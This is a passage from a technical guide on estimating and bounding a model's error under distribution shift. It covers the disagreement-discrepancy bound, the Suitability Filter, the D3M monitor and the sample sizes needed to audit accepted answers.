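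### An upper bound from a model trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try to find an upper limit on the error instead of its most likely value. A model's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the right answers, so

target error = source error + (disagreement with the right answers on the target − the same on the source)

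The term in brackets is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the right answers with a second model, the "critic", which they train to agree with the tested model on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. The critic's disagreement on the target minus its disagreement on the source is the disagreement discrepancy. If the discrepancy is at least as large as the unknown term, then with probability at least 1 − δ

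target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + √((n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) ÷ (2 × n × m))

where n is the number of labeled source examples and m the number of unlabeled target ones. Suppose the tested model has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of the source and 22% of the target. The discrepancy is 18 points, which gives 28%. With 5,000 examples from each domain and δ = 1%, the last term adds 4.8 points, so the bound is 32.8%.

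The critic is a linear classifier that uses either the tested network's internal features or its raw score for each category. A poorly trained critic disagrees too little, which makes the bound too low, so Rosenfeld and Garg designed a new training objective. Critics trained with it reached an average discrepancy of 33 points on held-out data, compared with 32 and 17 for two earlier objectives.

The bound was tested on 11 image datasets, with δ = 1%. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target inputs look alike.

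| Method | Shifts where true error was within the estimate | Average overestimate of accuracy on the other shifts | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.5% | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| ATC, entropy | 28.9% | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Discrepancy bound, raw scores | 98.9% | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| Discrepancy bound, internal features | 100% | none | 28.1 |

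ATC overestimated accuracy on 71% of the shifts, whereas an unbiased estimator would do so about half the time. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that ATC, average confidence and confidence optimal transport overestimated accuracy by more as true accuracy fell. The bound they proposed remained valid even when accuracy dropped by as much as 70 points.

The bound is usually far above the true error. The version using raw scores was off by 15 points on average, so a user with a 5% error limit could rarely use it to approve a model.

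A simpler option is to subtract a fixed safety margin from ATC's accuracy estimates. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on each dataset in turn, using a margin learned from all the others. They aimed for 95% of the adjusted estimates to be no higher than the true accuracy, and 94.4% were. The MAE was 15.0, about the same as for their bound. But the adjusted estimates that were still too high were off by 8.8 points on average.

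The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the right answers. This predictably fails for networks trained to make source and target inputs look alike, because the critic then has little information to tell them apart. On such networks, the raw-score bound held on only 75% of shifts. Failures under concept shift are harder to anticipate. If the right answers change but the inputs don't, the critic can't agree with the model on the source and disagree on the same inputs in the target. The discrepancy is then near zero, and the bound stays close to the source error no matter how many of the model's answers have become wrong.

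Target labels can sometimes prove that the assumption held. They do so when the observed target error is so far below the bound that chance can't explain the gap. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, this worked for 56% using internal features and 26% using raw scores. The assumption may still have held for the remaining shifts.

A user could check a cutoff by training the critic only on inputs that score above it. This check is a derivation, not a published test, and it can fail, as the example with inputs A and B shows. The best critic for all inputs disagrees with the model only on A, which makes up 55% of the source and 76% of the target. Without the sampling term, the bound is the 15% source error plus the 21-point discrepancy, or 36%, and it holds under both label shift and covariate shift. If the model answers only B, the accepted inputs are the same in both domains, so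 the discrepancy is zero and the bound drops to 11.1%. Under label shift, however, the true error on B is 33.3%.

The bound also needs a lot of data. In the three-band example, a cutoff of 0.7 accepts 800 source answers and 600 target answers. With δ = 10%, the sampling term is 8.8 points. Adding the source error of 6.9% gives 15.7%, which is over the 10% limit even if the critic's measured discrepancy is zero.

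### Testing for a fall in accuracy

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy on new data has fallen by more than a margin the user chooses. It computes 12 measures of the model's output for each input, such as the top probability and the entropy. A small model, trained on labeled source data, uses these measures to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The filter then compares the average estimate on a labeled source test set with the average on the new data.

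The filter assumes accuracy has fallen too far unless the data show otherwise. It returns "suitable" if they do and "inconclusive" if they don't, so having too little data doesn't lead to approval.

Suppose the average estimated accuracy is 85% on 2,000 test examples and 84% on 1,000 new ones, and the user allows a three-point fall. The lowest acceptable average is then 82%, two points below the new one. If the estimates for individual examples have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points. If the true fall were three points, an observed fall of one point or less would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so the filter returns "suitable". If the new average were 83%, the corresponding chance would be about 10%, and a test at the 5% level would be inconclusive.

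The table shows how often the filter wrongly returned "suitable" with a margin of zero and a 5% target for such mistakes.

| Data | New data from the source domain | New data from a shifted domain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Online comments | 0.2% | not tested |

All five rates are below 5%, but they are uncertain because each dataset has only three trained models. The 3.1% rate has a margin of error of nearly nine points either way. In about 8,400 trials on the satellite images, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. These trials reuse the same three models and 46 slices of new data, so they provide much less evidence than 8,400 independent trials would.

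The 5% limit on wrong approvals is only guaranteed if the user knows how far the estimated chances are from true accuracy in both domains. Pouget and colleagues propose measuring this on a small labeled sample from the target and adjusting the margin:

new margin = old margin + overestimate on the test set − overestimate on the target

For example, if the small model overestimates accuracy by one point on the test set and six on the target, the five-point difference reduces a three-point margin to −2. Estimated accuracy would then have to be at least two points higher on the target than on the test set. With 100 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of four points, so the adjustment could be off by several points. The experiments in the table didn't use this adjustment.

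The filter uses no labels, so it misses any rise in error that doesn't change the model's scores. Pouget and colleagues designed it for covariate shift and say it doesn't address label shift. It also compares average accuracy, so a user who sets a cutoff would need to run it on the accepted answers alone.

### An alarm for unusual disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a monitor called D3M that checks small batches of inputs as they arrive. The network's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each category instead of a single score. Random draws from that range give alternative sets of answers, much as a second model would. The monitor works like this:

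1. Take many random batches of held-out source inputs. For each batch, draw many sets of alternative answers and record the largest share that differs from the model's own answers.
2. Find the level that only 10% of these records exceed.
3. Compute the same figure for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it reaches that level.

If the inputs haven't changed, about 10% of batches will cause a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often D3M detected shifts known to reduce accuracy and compared it with Detectron, an earlier monitor that has to keep the training data and train further on each batch.

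| Shift | Monitor | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart disease, other hospitals | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tumor slides, other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Tumor slides, other hospitals | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

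D3M detected the change in tumor slides well but missed about a quarter of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, even with 50 inputs per batch. Its results on heart disease varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. Nguyen and colleagues averaged only the runs in which the false alarm rate on source data stayed below 10%. A user can select runs the same way, since this needs no target labels.

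They also tested D3M on hospital records, where the model predicted which patients would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on pre-2018 data and ran it on later patients, its performance barely changed. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that only measure changes in the inputs raised many. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed much older patients into the test data, its performance fell, and D3M raised alarms more often as the share of older patients grew.

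Even when the right answer to each input stays the same, as the theory behind D3M assumes, an accuracy drop can be undetectable at any batch size. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for an idealized version of D3M that searches all models with low enough source error for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. If the largest disagreement is no greater on the target than on the source, the detection rate is low whenever the false alarm rate is low. This condition is more likely when the deployed model is poorly trained, because many models with low enough source error then already disagree with it on the source.

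Unlike the suitability filter, D3M usually raises no alarm when it has too little data, so getting no alarm on ten inputs is weak evidence that accuracy has held up. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with each batch, reaching 65% after ten batches of unchanged data.

D3M needs a model with the special last layer, so it doesn't work for a language model that classifies inputs by following a prompt.

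### Labeling a sample of accepted answers

The most reliable check is to have someone grade a random sample of the answers the model gives at the chosen cutoff. This directly measures the error rate among accepted answers, so it works under every kind of shift, including concept shift.

Suppose the error limit is 5%. If accepted error were exactly 5%, each sampled answer would have a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 59 would be right is

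0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

If accepted error were 5% or higher, the chance that 59 randomly sampled accepted answers would all be right is below 5%. So if all 59 are right, the user can say with 95% confidence that accepted error is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance of all 58 being right at 5% error is 5.1%.

One wrong answer among the 59 raises the upper limit from 5% to 7.8%. To allow for one error, the sample has to be larger from the start. With 93 answers, the chance of at most one error at a 5% error rate is

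0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² = 0.8% + 4.1% = 5.0%

The table gives the sample size needed for 95% confidence at three error limits.

| Error limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The user should fix the sample size and the number of errors allowed before looking at any answers. Starting with 59 answers and extending the sample to 93 if one is wrong gives a model with a 5% error rate two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%.

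A small audit often fails good systems. If accepted error is really 2%, a sample of 59 has no errors only 30% of the time. A sample of 181, with up to four errors allowed, gives the same guarantee and passes that system 70% of the time. For the same reason, a cutoff whose predicted error is right at the limit is a poor choice, because it will almost certainly fail the audit even if the prediction is correct.

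An audit can find errors that don't appear in any score. In the three-band example, extra errors in the top band raised the error rate among accepted answers to 13.8%. To pass with a 10% limit, the audit must find no errors in 29 answers. At an error rate of 13.8%, the chance of passing is 1.4%.

The result holds only if the user draws the sample at random from the accepted answers and the labels are right. Using another language model to mark the answers would bring back the problem of shared mistakes. Trying several cutoffs on the same sample requires the corrections described earlier for searching with labels. The audit also provides little evidence about small groups. If 2% of accepted answers are about a rare disease, a sample of 59 will contain about one of them. The audit covers only the period when the answers were given, so the user needs a new sample if the domain changes later.

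### When the checks conflict

A cautious user should give more weight to one warning than to several passes, because the label-free checks can all miss the same errors. If the correct answers change but the inputs stay the same, none of the four checks detects it, so passing all four is no better evidence than passing one.

A discrepancy bound far above the estimated error is a warning that the unlabeled data can't rule out a much higher error. If ATC estimates an error of 6% and the bound is 25%, both could be working as designed, since the bound is usually far too high. The next step is to label some answers.

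A properly drawn audit is stronger evidence about accepted error than the label-free checks. If the model passes all of those checks but fails the audit, it should stop answering at that cutoff. If D3M raises an alarm but the model passes an audit drawn after the alarm, it can continue, since the change may mostly affect inputs the model already declines to answer. An audit drawn before the alarm isn't enough to justify continuing.

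While the model withholds its answers, the people who handle the inputs instead can supply labels for the audit if they label a random sample of the inputs the model would have answered.

Raising the cutoff is not a safe substitute for labels, as the earlier examples showed, and it also weakens the evidence from an audit that has already passed. Suppose all 59 audited answers were right at a cutoff of 0.7 in the three-band example, and the user then raises the cutoff to 0.8. Only about 44 of those answers would still be accepted, and 44 right answers show only that the error rate among accepted answers is below 6.6%.
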